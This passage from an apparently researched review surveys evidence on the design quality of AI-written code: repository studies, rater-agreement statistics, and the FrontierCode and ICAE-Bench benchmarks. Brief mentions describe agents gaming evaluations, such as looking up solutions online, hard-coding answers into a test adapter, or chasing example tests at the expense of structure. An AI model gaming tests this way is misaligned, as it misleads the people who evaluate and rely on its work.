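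Metrics from real projects are hard to interpret because, unlike in benchmarks, nobody controls the size of the job. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 GitHub repositories that had started using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with 1,380 similar repositories that had not.

The method is called difference-in-differences. If warnings grew by 50% in projects that adopted Cursor and by 15% over the same months in similar projects that did not, the method attributes the rest of the growth to Cursor, an increase of about 30% (1.50 / 1.15 ≈ 1.30). This assumes that warnings would have grown at the same rate in both groups without Cursor. He and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups' trends before adoption, which makes the assumption more plausible but can't prove it.

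After adoption, SonarQube warnings rose by an average of 30.3% and total cognitive complexity by 41.6%. Duplication did not rise significantly. Projects added many more lines, but only for the first two months, whereas the increases in warnings and complexity lasted.

These are totals for a whole repository, and much of the increase is due to the program getting larger. In a second model with stronger controls for the growth of the code, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, and its effect on complexity shrank to about 9%. The 9% is the better estimate of how much more complex code written with Cursor is than other code, though the 41.6% may be closer to the increase in complexity that the project's developers have to deal with.

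He and colleagues also examined whether complexity slows a project down. Their coefficient of −0.718 implies that when complexity doubles, the number of lines added in the next month falls by about 39%. The paper reports a fall of 64.5%, but that is the rise the same coefficient implies when complexity halves. This result comes closest, of all those from AI-era repositories, to showing that a static metric predicts later maintenance cost. However, lines added are a poor measure of that cost, because a team may add few lines in a month when it is simplifying its code or has lost interest in the project.

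The study can attribute changes in a project to its visible adoption of Cursor, along with anything else that tended to happen at the same time, but not to particular lines of code. He and colleagues detected adoption from a settings file, which proves only that someone set the tool up. But the effects on quality were stronger where the people who edited that file also wrote at least 80% of the commits (the individual changes saved to a project's history).

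Projects in both groups may also have used other AI tools, so the comparison is between Cursor and ordinary practice that may already have included some AI. Earlier AI use can make a big difference to the results. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) applied a similar method to projects that received their first pull request from an agent, and found large gains in speed only in projects with no visible earlier use of other AI tools. The Cursor data also end in August 2025, so they cover much weaker models than today's.

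### Following the commits

In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) collected 302,579 commits carrying an AI tool's name from 6,299 repositories. They ran automatic checkers on the code before and after each commit, and attributed any new problem to the commit if it was on a line the commit had changed.

About 91% of the commits introduced no new problems, and the rest introduced 484,366. Code smells made up 89.3% of these, and the most common were overly broad error handling and unused variables. The commits removed slightly more smells than they added (439,817 against 432,748), but they introduced about 1.5 times as many security problems as they fixed. In a sample checked by hand, about one in seven reported problems was a false alarm.

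Liu and colleagues found that 22.7% of the problems they could track were still in the latest version of the code, and they call these persistent debt. We can't tell whether 22.7% is high without a figure for human commits. They left out a human comparison on purpose, because developers often use AI without leaving any trace and a supposedly human group would include a lot of AI-assisted code. Their method can therefore link a problem to a commit labeled as AI, but it can't show that a person would have avoided the problem. They also state that their tools did not cover architectural debt.

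*Beyond Bug Fixes* (Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy, 2026) used SonarQube in much the same way on 1,210 merged bug fixes by five agents. About 16% of the fixes introduced at least one issue. The estimated debt totaled about 145 hours, or about seven minutes per fix, which the research on repair times suggests is still too high. Cursor had by far the most issues per fix, but 233 of its 331 issues came from one pull request. Once the researchers divided by the number of lines changed, the differences between agents were no longer statistically significant. This study has no human comparison either.

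### Matched human code

In *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) identified AI-generated code by searching for comments such as "generated by ChatGPT" and working out which function or file each comment referred to. For comparison, they matched that code with code of similar length from the same repository, in the same language, written before the first sign of AI use there. This gave them 36,855 matched functions and other small pieces of code, and 7,471 matched files.

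Most of the differences across the 77 metrics were tiny. In Python, for instance, human-written classes were slightly more complex and more strongly coupled to other classes, but by at most 0.13 standard deviations. Many differences were statistically significant only because the sample was large.

This finding is compatible with the Cursor study, though the two seem to conflict. Mao and colleagues compared pieces of code of about the same length, so they could not have detected an AI tool that writes 60 lines where a person would write 30. The Cursor study, by He and colleagues, measured whole repositories, where the extra lines add to the total. Together, the results suggest that AI tools mainly give projects more code, with roughly the same complexity per line.

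The results on duplication are harder to reconcile. Mao and colleagues found that 14.3% of lines in AI-written files were duplicates, compared with 27.6% in human-written files, but Huang and colleagues found more duplication from agents than from people in the crewAI project. The results may differ because Mao and colleagues used a tool that detects copied text, while Huang and colleagues compared what functions mean. When an agent writes a second version of an existing function in different words, there is no copied text to detect, but maintainers still have to look after both functions.

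This study provides limited evidence about the effect of agents. Developers who credit ChatGPT in a comment are probably not typical. Most of the code came from chatbots, and a person had often selected and edited it. The human-written code is also older, so some differences may reflect changes in the project over time.

### How long agent code lasts

Researchers can also skip the metrics and track what happens to code after it is merged. GitClear, a company that sells code-analysis software, published early figures suggesting that developers revise AI-assisted code sooner. Its reports use totals across millions of changed lines, so they can't separate the effect of AI from other changes in those years. GitClear also has a commercial interest in the subject, and its figures are best treated as a reason to look further.

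Academic studies have since produced conflicting results on how much maintenance AI-generated code needs. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (Sawada, Yamaguchi et al., 2026) found that developers changed AI-generated files less often than human-written ones. Mao and colleagues found more follow-up changes to AI-assisted code within 90 days, though a few commits accounted for most of them. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) found no significant difference between agent and human code in how soon developers changed or removed lines, but agent code received bug fixes at 1.49 times the rate of human code.

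*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) shows that choices in the analysis can produce disagreements like these. The study followed 854,139 lines from 2,802 merged pull requests and analysed them in 88 defensible ways. Code from agents that work under a developer's supervision, mostly GitHub Copilot, tended to last longer than human code, and the choices affected only the size of the difference.

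For Devin, an agent that works autonomously, the result depended on how the data were analyzed. In comparisons across repositories that treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 analyses found that developers changed Devin's code sooner than human code. But one commit often changes hundreds of lines, so lines in the same repository are far from independent. After Rahman and colleagues allowed for this, only 3 of the 22 still found a difference, no more than they got by shuffling the labels at random. The excess of bug fixes that Xia and Miller reported also depended on the method used to classify changes as bug fixes.

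Even a firm answer would be hard to interpret as a measure of design. A well-designed module may need few changes, but code also stays the same when nobody uses the feature or when developers are afraid to touch it. The repository's history also doesn't record how long a change took.

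## How far do experts agree about design quality?

The maintainers in METR's study accepted only 68% of the fixes that their own projects had merged, so one expert's verdict is a weak basis for a score. Asking several experts helps if they broadly agree. Research suggests that they agree well about visible features, such as whether a function is too long, and much less about whether code needs restructuring. Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy. In the four-company study, two consultants ranked the four versions almost identically, but their rankings predicted the later work poorly.

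### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement, the share of items that two raters grade the same way, is misleading when most code gets the same grade. Suppose two raters each call 80 of 100 files good and 20 bad, and they give the same grade to 76 files. If both had assigned those grades at random, they would still have agreed on about 68 files (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). Of the 20 files that one rater calls bad, the other calls only 8 bad.

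Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With observed agreement *p*ₒ and chance agreement *p*ₑ,

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Here κ = (0.76 − 0.68) / 0.32 = 0.25. If each rater had called half the files bad, the same 76% agreement would give a kappa of 0.52. Cohen's kappa is for two raters, and Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more.

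Krippendorff's alpha uses disagreement instead: α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance). It works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, and it can weight large disagreements more heavily than small ones. On a four-point scale, for example, a gap of three points can count nine times as much as a gap of one.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) suits numerical scores. It splits the variation in scores into differences between pieces of code that the raters agree on, differences in how harsh the raters are, and everything else:

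ICC = *V*(code) / (*V*(code) + *V*(rater) + *V*(rest)).

If the three parts are 2, 1 and 2, the ICC is 2/5 = 0.4. If only the order of the scores matters, harshness drops out of the formula and the ICC rises to 2/4 = 0.5.

### How many raters are enough?

Averaging several raters cancels out some of their individual differences. If one rater has reliability *R*, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of *k* raters:

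*R*ₖ = *kR* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*R*).

With *R* = 0.4, four raters reach 1.6 / 2.2 ≈ 0.73, and it takes six to reach 0.8.

Reliability also limits how strongly ratings can correlate with other measures, such as maintenance effort. If the disagreement between raters is random error, the correlation can't exceed √*R*, where *R* is the reliability of the ratings. In this example, the limit is 0.63 for one rater and 0.89 for six.

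The formula assumes that raters' errors are unrelated to each other. If every rater scores long files too harshly, averaging the scores of a hundred raters won't remove that bias.

### Seventy professionals and 519 classes

Schnappinger, Fietzke and Pretschner (2020), in *Defining a Software Maintainability Dataset*, collected 1,976 ratings from 70 developers, quality analysts and researchers. The code came from nine Java projects, five open-source and four commercial. Raters read one class (a unit of data and functions, usually in its own file) at a time and used a four-point scale to rate their agreement with five statements: the code is easy to read, its meaning is clear, it is complex, it should be split into smaller pieces, and overall it is maintainable. At least three people rated each of the 519 classes in the final dataset.

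Two experts who rated the same class gave different answers to at least one of the five questions in 73.4% of cases. That figure overstates disagreement on any single question, because five questions give raters many chances to differ. If the answers were independent, raters who agreed on each question 77% of the time would still differ on at least one in about 73% of cases. It is more worrying that in 17.2% of pairs, the answers differed by an average of more than one point per question. One class got nearly opposite ratings, and it contained evidence for both: it mixed simple and complex functions, and had obscure variable names but good documentation.

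Schnappinger and colleagues used a statistical method to combine the ratings of each class into one label. The method takes a weighted vote, estimates how often each rater disagrees with the result, gives less weight to those who disagree often, and repeats these steps. It labeled 78% of the classes maintainable.

Schnappinger and colleagues did not calculate a chance-corrected measure of agreement, but it can be roughly estimated. Borg, Ezzouhri and Tornhill (2024), in *Ghost Echoes Revealed*, report that the average expert matched the consensus in 70% of cases. This probably refers to the four-point scale, on which random grading would give about 37% agreement. Kappa would then be about (0.70 − 0.37) / (1 − 0.37) = 0.52. This estimate is too high, because each expert's own rating helped to form the consensus.

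The raters saw only the class they were rating, so they could not judge coupling or duplication between files. Their ratings are therefore weak evidence about architecture.

### Do developers see the same faults?

Mäntylä (2005), in *Two Experiments on Subjective Evaluation of Code Evolvability*, asked students to judge ten functions from one program. In the first experiment, about 45 students heard a 20-minute introduction and received descriptions of three code smells. They had exactly five minutes per function to score each smell and say whether they would refactor the function (restructure it without changing what it does). In the second experiment, 36 other students answered only the refactoring question, online and at their own pace.

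Mäntylä measured agreement with Kendall's *W*, which measures how similarly raters rank the same items, from 0 to 1. For *m* raters, the average rank correlation between pairs of raters is (*mW* − 1) / (*m* − 1). The table adds this correlation and a Spearman-Brown estimate of how many raters would be needed for a reliability of 0.8.

| Question about the function | Kendall's *W* | Average correlation between two raters | Raters needed for 0.8 |
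|---|---|---|---|
| Does it take too many parameters? | 0.816 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Is it too long? | 0.777 | 0.77 | 2 |
| Would you refactor it? (second experiment) | 0.397 | 0.38 | 7 |
| Would you refactor it? (first experiment) | 0.353 | 0.34 | 8 |
| Does it have feature envy? | 0.238 | 0.22 | 15 |

For comparison, Mäntylä calculated a *W* of 0.888 for the five judges at a ski-jumping competition.

Narrow questions seem to raise agreement only when the answer is easy to see. Feature envy is also a narrow question, but raters agreed on it least. It requires them to consider whether a function belongs in a different class, which makes it the closest of these questions to architecture. The questions with high agreement also need human raters least. Code metrics explained more than 70% of the variation in the scores for length and parameters, but only about 30% in refactoring decisions.

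Alkharabsheh, Alawadi and colleagues found even less agreement in *Analysing Agreement among Different Evaluators in God Class and Feature Envy Detection*. They asked 92 people from 20 countries whether five classes from Apache Lucene, a search library, had feature envy or were "god classes", which do too much of a program's work. Fleiss' kappa was 0.013 for feature envy and −0.005 for god classes, so people agreed about as often as they would by chance. Among people with more than five years' experience, kappa for god classes was only 0.03. It reached 0.18 among the 23 Europeans, but the researchers ran more than 100 such analyses, so a few high values would be expected by chance.

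Five classes are a very small sample. If all five were borderline cases, even good raters would have agreed little. About a fifth of the respondents also had no experience with design smells, although excluding them barely changed the result.

Vague definitions explain part of the disagreement. Alkharabsheh and colleagues also ran five detection programs on 12,587 classes. Each program flagged between 159 and 1,235 classes as god classes, and only 24 classes were on all five lists. Each program applies its own definition consistently, so carelessness can't explain the differences.

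### Which metrics match the experts?

Borg and colleagues tested how well several tools reproduce the experts' consensus on the 304 open-source classes in the Schnappinger dataset, 66 of which the experts judged hard to maintain. One tool was Code Health, a score from the company CodeScene that combines 25 code smells. Another was a model from *Replication and Extension of Schnappinger's Study on Human-level Ordinal Maintainability Prediction* that learned from the expert ratings how to combine 33 simple metrics. The crudest method flags every file with more than 275 lines.

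The counts in the table are approximate because they were calculated from the published rates. AUC is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen bad file as worse than a randomly chosen good one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Bad files found (of 66) | False alarms (of 238 good files) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned model | 53 | 11 | 0.97 |
| Code Health | 51 | 6 | 0.95 |
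| More than 275 lines | 47 | 7 | 0.95 |
| Maintainability Index | 36 | 20 | 0.89 |
| SonarQube repair time | 33 | 11 | 0.86 |
| SonarQube debt ratio | 8 | 62 | 0.60 |

SonarQube's debt ratio does badly because it divides by length, which makes trivial faults in tiny files look serious. One five-line class that the experts considered maintainable broke three rules, with an estimated repair time of 35 minutes. SonarQube estimates writing time at 30 minutes per line, or 150 minutes for this class, so the ratio is 23% and the grade is D.

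Borg and colleagues emphasize that Code Health outperforms the average human expert. All three researchers have ties to CodeScene (one founded it, one leads its research and one was an intern there). Code Health scored 0.96 on F1 and the average expert scored 0.88. F1 combines the share of files labeled maintainable that really are with the share of maintainable files that get the label. The comparison is less impressive than it sounds because 78% of the files are maintainable, so labeling every file maintainable would also score 0.88.

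Code Health catches about four more bad files than counting lines does, with one fewer false alarm. The line count's threshold comes from earlier work on the same dataset, which gave it some advantage. Schnappinger, Fietzke and Pretschner, in *Human-level Ordinal Maintainability Prediction Based on Static Code Metrics*, also found that the sizes of a class and its functions were among the best predictors of the ratings.

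File length also predicted working time in the four-company study, so the experts may be right to dislike long files. But the rating task encouraged that dislike, because the experts saw only one class at a time, which hid most other aspects of design, and one of the five statements was about whether the code should be split up. A tool that matches these ratings reproduces expert opinion of single files, and the dataset doesn't record how much work those files later took.

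### Two consultants and four versions

In the four-company study, expert judgment can be checked against later maintenance work. Anda, in *Assessment of Software System Evolvability*, asked two experienced Java consultants to assess the four versions separately, years before that work. They chose their own criteria, which turned out to be similar and included simplicity, naming and a design suited to the size of the system. Yamashita and Counsell (2012), in *Code smells as system-level indicators of maintainability*, compared the consultants' rankings with the hours and defects in the maintenance project. In the table, a rank of 1 means easiest to maintain.

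| Version | First consultant | Second consultant | Actual maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The two consultants' rankings have a rank correlation of 0.8 with each other, but only 0.2 and −0.4 with the actual outcome. Four versions are too few to establish that experts predict badly. The outcome is also uncertain, because it relies on one or two developers per version. Without the slower of its two developers, version A would have ranked first on hours.

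In Yamashita and Counsell's comparison, a simple count of code smells did better than expert judgment, although their abstract calls expert judgment the most accurate approach. They sorted the versions into high, medium and low maintainability. The consultants put two of the four in the right group and the smell count put three. Yamashita and Counsell report kappas of 0.50 and 0.75, but those are the raw shares of correct placements. Corrected for chance, the kappas are 0.20 and 0.64.

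The consultants' comments were more accurate than their rankings. They expected version C to be easy to change in small ways but unrealistic to extend much, and they thought D might be a better choice than A if the system had to grow a lot. The maintenance tasks were small or medium-sized, and C was the easiest to work on. Anda had asked the consultants to consider the long-term consequences of each design, so their rankings were partly predictions about long-term effects that the maintenance project didn't test.

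The consultants disagreed only about priorities. The first cared more about size and simplicity and ranked the huge version B last. The second cared more about object-oriented design principles and ranked version C last because its code was messy.

### Who rates, and how

Seniority seems to matter less than knowledge of the particular program. Jørgensen and Sjøberg, in *Impact of Experience on Maintenance Skills*, studied 54 maintainers at a Norwegian company. Beyond a medium level, more general experience did not reduce how often they ran into major unexpected problems, but experience with the application did. The study looked at maintenance work, so it is only indirect evidence about how people rate code.

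Familiarity with the code also affects ratings. In *Subjective Evaluation of Software Evolvability Using Code Smells*, Mäntylä found that ratings depended on whether raters had written the code, how well they knew the software and what role they had in the organisation. Yamashita and Counsell, summarizing this research, say that developers reported more smells in modules they knew less well. An outside expert may therefore mistake unfamiliar code for bad code, though an author may have stopped noticing faults in their own code.

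People who work together also agree more. In the Schnappinger dataset, serious disagreement occurred in 9.9% of pairs within one company, compared with 17.2% overall. Colleagues may agree more because they know the same relevant facts or just because they have the same habits, and the agreement figures don't show which.

Less evidence exists on whether more time increases agreement. Mäntylä's students who had a fixed five minutes per function agreed on refactoring about as much as those who worked at their own pace, but the two groups also differed in their training and in the wording of the question. In the survey by Alkharabsheh and colleagues, excluding respondents who finished in under five minutes did not produce agreement.

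Asking raters which of two designs is better, instead of asking them to score each one, removes the effect of some raters being harsher than others. In the ICC example, this would raise reliability from 0.4 to about 0.5. Raters with different priorities can still disagree, as Anda's two consultants did about which version was worst, even though they ranked the versions against one another. A comparison also doesn't show whether both designs are bad.

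### One expert reads an agent's code

A single review is more useful when the reviewer gives reasons that others can check. In *Assessing internal quality while coding with an agent*, Doernenburg (2026) describes using agents to add GitLab support to CCMenu, a Mac application that shows the status of a project's automated builds. CCMenu already supported GitHub, a similar service.

GitLab requires an access token for requests for restricted information, but not for public information. CCMenu's existing code declares the token as optional, so the compiler forces any function that receives it to handle the case where it is missing. In the new GitLab functions, the agent declared the token as required. This caused an error when other code passed an optional token to one of them, and the agent fixed it by substituting an empty string whenever the token was missing.

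The program worked, but an empty string now meant "no token", which the compiler can't enforce. Every call to these functions also needed the same substitution. The better fix was to make the token optional by adding a question mark to the function's declaration.

Doernenburg found other problems in code that worked. An agent proposed adding an unnecessary cache. It wrote complicated logic to handle an overlap between users and organisations that exists on GitHub but not on GitLab. In several places, it also wrote new code to build web addresses, although CCMenu already had functions for this, and the new code often lacked some of their features.

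This is one opinion from a reviewer who knew that an agent had written the code, and Doernenburg calls it an anecdote. The models are also old. The token problem came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Doernenburg found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote better code, though still not high-quality code.

Some of these findings depend less on the reviewer's judgment than others. Anyone can confirm that the new address-building code lacks a feature that the old code has. The complaint about the empty string depends on a view of good design, but part of the extra work is easy to count, since the empty string takes one edit per call instead of one edit to the declaration. Whether a cache is unnecessary depends partly on how heavily people will use the program. A reviewer who expected much heavier use could disagree with Doernenburg without either of them making a mistake.

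### Is disagreement just noise?

Experts can disagree about a design because they expect the code to change in different ways, so low agreement does not necessarily mean that their ratings are mostly noise. Some ratings surely are noise, since people get tired, skim the code or misread the question.

Two reviewers can agree about everything in the code and still reach opposite verdicts on its design because they disagree about how likely future changes are. Suppose again that a table of languages in SlopCodeBench's code-search tool takes one extra hour now and saves four hours if new languages arrive. One reviewer puts the chance of new languages at 10%, so the expected saving is 0.4 hours and the table isn't worth building. Another puts it at 60%, which makes the expected saving 2.4 hours, and wants the table.

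If the disagreement is noise, the remedy is to average more raters, train them, or ask clearer questions. Averaging doesn't help when reviewers expect different changes to the software. If six in ten expect no new languages, a narrow majority will prefer the hard-coded version. A thousand similar reviewers would give the same result more reliably, but it would mainly measure how many of them expect new languages. When expectations differ, the remedy is to tell reviewers which changes to assume or ask them to rate the design separately under each scenario, as Anda's consultants in effect did in their comments.

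An evaluator can find out how much of the disagreement is noise by asking the same people to rate the same code again after they have forgotten their first answers. In the ICC example, the leftover variation was 2. If each rater's first and second scores correlate at 0.5, all of it is noise. If they correlate at 0.9, only 0.4 is noise, and the other 1.6 comes from opinions that the raters consistently hold. Those opinions could be matters of taste, or they could reflect different expectations about how the code will change. If agreement rises once everyone knows which changes to assume, different expectations were at least part of the cause.

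The limit of √*R* on how well ratings can predict effort applies when disagreement is random error. When raters hold different but stable views, one of them may predict the work very well while the others don't, and averaging would hide this. The consensus method that Schnappinger and colleagues used assumes that every class has one true label and that disagreement is error, so it would give less weight to an expert who alone expected the right changes.

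## Can rubrics and language-model judges stand in for expert reviewers?

An expert writes a rubric once, stating what a good solution must do and how much each part counts. Tests and a language-model judge (a language model that grades code against a written question or rubric) can then apply those criteria to thousands of solutions that the expert never reads. This probably works for faults the expert anticipated. It is much less clear that the scores measure architectural judgment, because many of the criteria concern other things, and a judge can agree closely with experts while sharing their mistakes.

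### How FrontierCode grades a patch

The most elaborate benchmark of this kind is FrontierCode, from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 20 open-source developers built the benchmark's 150 tasks from 36 repositories they maintain, and spent over 40 hours on each task. The agent receives a short description and the project's guidelines for testing and style, and has to infer the rest.

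Each task has its own criteria, which the maintainer divides into blockers and non-blockers. A blocker is a fault that would stop the maintainer from merging the patch, such as a wrong result or a change to files the patch had no reason to touch. Non-blockers cover things like readability and type safety. The score is

score = 0 if the patch fails any blocker; otherwise, weight of the criteria it passes / weight of all criteria.

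Suppose the blockers carry 70% of the weight, readability 20% and type safety 10%. A patch that fails only on readability scores 80%, but a patch that fails a single blocker scores 0, however good the rest is. An average of 13% therefore mostly reflects how often agents fail at least one blocker, and doesn't mean the code is 13% as good as it should be.

For many criteria, the grading software adds the maintainer's tests to the repository and runs them, or runs a command such as the project's style checker.

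The software checks the agent's tests by running them on the original code, where they must fail. A test that passes on the broken code can't have detected the problem. But failing doesn't prove that a test is good. If the task asks for a new function, a test that calls it will fail on the old code simply because the function doesn't exist yet.

Fixed tests can unfairly fail good solutions when a task has many of them, as in the SWE-bench task whose tests import a function whose name the agent could only guess. FrontierCode addresses this with a tool called mutagent, which uses a language model to edit the tests, or sometimes the agent's code, so that names and wording match before the tests run. This removes a common source of unfair failures, provided the edits never hide a real bug.

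Scope criteria limit which files a patch may touch and how many lines it may change or add. A language model can also check whether a change stays inside a particular function.

To assess code quality, a judge reads the patch alongside a question from the maintainer and gives a score that must reach a threshold. Lu and colleagues favor judges for soft qualities, such as whether code is idiomatic or follows a preferred architectural pattern.

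Task authors also test their own rubrics by trying to pass with a deliberately wrong or lazy solution, then writing a valid but unusual one to see whether the rubric unfairly fails it. They write four more solutions at different levels of quality to check that the scores spread out, and Cognition's researchers review every task. These are good precautions, but the people who build a task also decide what counts as a correct grade. Lu and colleagues don't report how often the judge agrees with a maintainer who had no part in writing the rubric.

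### Two patches that print the same warning

One FrontierCode task comes from jsonschema, a C++ project that prints warnings from many places in its code. The agent has to write a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that adds the prefix "warning:" to a message and sends it to standard error, and then use this function for every warning in the project.

Some warnings have several lines. The maintainer wants the whole message to go through the new function, as in this simplified version:

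```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This option removes identifiers.\n"
              << "Other tools may reject the result.\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line through the function and wrote the rest straight to standard error, which C++ calls `std::cerr`:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This option removes identifiers.\n";
std::cerr << "Other tools may reject the result.\n";
```

Both versions print the same text, so a test of today's output can't distinguish them. The difference would matter if someone later changed `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a log file. That edit would redirect all the warning text in the maintainer's version, but only the first line of each long warning in Opus's. The remaining lines would still appear on screen until someone found and changed each one.

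This is a very small example of Parnas's information hiding. The destination for warnings could change, and only the maintainer's version confines that decision to one function. The agent's choice is partly excusable because, according to the task description, warnings always go to standard error. But the maintainer's version takes no extra work, so *c* in the earlier formula is about zero, and even a small chance of a later change justifies it.

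The criterion is a blocker, so Opus's patch scores 0 even though it prints every warning correctly. That seems harsh for a fault someone could fix in minutes, but the description asks the agent to encapsulate all warning logs, and Opus arguably did not. The patch fails partly on judgment and partly on following instructions, and the score doesn't separate the two.

### Scores from June to October 2026

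In June, Opus 4.8 led with 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks (Diamond), 34.3% on the 100 hardest (Main) and 51.8% on all 150. On Diamond, GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.7%. Each larger set includes the smaller ones, so Opus's averages imply about 55% on the middle 50 tasks and 87% on the easiest 50. Its 13.4% therefore depends heavily on which tasks Cognition put in Diamond.

Cognition has since revised the benchmark twice. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that version 1.1 gives a score of zero to runs that Cognition flags for unfair use of the internet, such as looking up the solution. Version 2.0 has new tasks from more repositories. On average, its reference solutions change 89% more lines and 67% more files than those in version 1.1. The table shows the scores in Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), with version 1.1 scores for the Main set.

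| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 (Cognition) | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

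These results don't include Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, the strongest public models in November. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports that the older Claude Fable 5.1 scored 50.9% on version 1.1.

Small score gaps between models are weak evidence that one is better. If scores on individual tasks have a standard deviation of 40 points, an average over 100 tasks has a standard error of 4 points. Comparing two models on the same tasks is more precise, but probably not precise enough to rank Opus 5.5 above GPT-6 Astra on version 1.1. Cognition also reports each model at whichever reasoning effort scored best, which slightly inflates every model's score.

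The lower scores on version 2.0 don't show that agents design larger changes badly, because its tasks also have 43% more blockers and an attempt has to pass every one. An agent that independently passes each blocker 95% of the time would pass all ten in 60% of attempts, but all fourteen in only 49%. That drop is about as big as the one the top two models had, even though the agent is no worse at any single criterion.

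Many of the new requirements also concern correctness. Cognition highlights criteria for "thoroughness", which cover what an agent should infer. For example, when a bug report mentions one piece of code and a related piece has the same bug, the agent should fix both. This is valuable, and an agent that searches for related code may well design better too, but it can fix the bug in both places without considering why the code is duplicated.

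### How many criteria are about architecture?

Cognition has not published a breakdown of its criteria. A contributor informally estimates that there are about 3,000, or 20 per task, and that a language model judges around 60% of them. This estimate doesn't show whether the model is judging variable names or the division of responsibilities between modules.

Lu and colleagues list six qualities that the criteria assess: correct behaviour, no damage to other code, clean builds and formatting, useful tests, limited scope, and code quality. Only the last explicitly includes design, and it also covers readability and project conventions, which an agent can often satisfy by copying nearby files. Version 2.0's emphasis on reusing existing abstractions is more relevant to architectural judgment, since Doernenburg found agents rewriting functions that a project already had, as did Huang and colleagues.

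Scope limits could even discourage good architecture. In Apache DataFusion's subquery code, a limit on changed files would have favored yet another special case over the general redesign that the maintainers eventually began. FrontierCode's maintainers can avoid this by setting limits that allow any restructuring they consider necessary. But then the rubric rewards the restructuring its author had in mind, and an agent that finds a different one may exceed the limits.

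### Who can check the benchmark?

Cognition has a commercial interest in the results. It sells Devin, and it advertised its own coding model, SWE-2, as scoring within one point of Claude Fable 5.1 on version 1.1 at a 64% lower cost. To its credit, Cognition published the version 2.0 results, in which SWE-2 fell from third to sixth among the eight models in the table.

SWE-2's fall does little to show that Cognition tuned it to the older tasks, because Kimi K3, the model Cognition trained further to build SWE-2, fell by almost the same amount. SWE-2 led Kimi K3 by 5.8 points on version 1.1 and 6.2 on version 2.0, so the gains from the extra training carried over to the new tasks.

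Cognition's main claim about grading accuracy is harder to assess because Lu and colleagues state it in two ways that are not equivalent. At one point, they report that FrontierCode has an 81% lower false positive rate than SWE-Bench Pro, meaning that it passes fewer bad solutions. Elsewhere, they say that it makes 81% fewer misclassification errors than other leading benchmarks, and those errors would also include failing good solutions. If another benchmark wrongly passed 100 solutions and wrongly failed 100, cutting only the wrong passes by 81% would reduce total errors from 200 to 119, or by about 40%.

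SWE-Bench Pro, with the many broken tasks that OpenAI found, is also an easy benchmark to beat on accuracy.

Outsiders can't settle the question, because Cognition keeps the tasks private to stop models from training on them. Epoch AI takes its FrontierCode results from Cognition's leaderboard and labels version 1.1 "Not enough info". The label appears to come from Epoch's benchmark reviews. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a batch in which Epoch rated one benchmark as verified and three as flawed, and had too little information to rate four others. So the label isn't evidence that FrontierCode is bad. But because the tasks are private, readers have to trust both the rubrics and the judge, and Cognition itself competes in the rankings.

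### A design score for whole projects

Small patches involve few architectural decisions, so a whole program might give a judge more to assess. *ICAE-Bench* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 480 vague requests for software projects, 40 in each of 12 programming languages. Each request comes from a real open-source project whose code the agent never sees. The agent can ask a simulated customer up to 16 questions before delivering the program.

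Hidden tests check the new program's behaviour. A language model, called the critic, scores the new program's design by reading its source code and the original's, without running either. Among other things, the critic checks whether the main logic is separate from the adapter, the code that connects the program to the tests. This is an architectural question that tests miss, since an agent can pass them with answers written directly into the adapter.

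| Model | Tests passed | Design score | Length compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.2% | 44.4% | 9.8 times |
| GPT-5.5 | 37.2% | 36.5% | 1.5 times |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27.0% | 28.6% | 2.2 times |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.6% | 37.1% | 0.16 times |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.8% | 37.5% | 0.16 times |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.8% | 23.1% | 1.2 times |

The design score differs from the test score. Sonnet 4.6 passes far fewer tests than GPT-5.5 but gets a slightly higher design score. MiniMax M2.5 gets 23.1% for design while passing almost no tests. It is unclear what good design means for a program that doesn't work.

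Peng and colleagues also gave GLM-5.1 example test files that it could run, on a subset of 50 smaller projects. The share of tests it passed rose from 37.4% to 61.8%, but its design score fell from 43.2% to 38.5%. Perhaps the agent concentrated on passing the examples and neglected the structure. But with only one model and 50 projects, the drop of about five points in design score could easily be noise.

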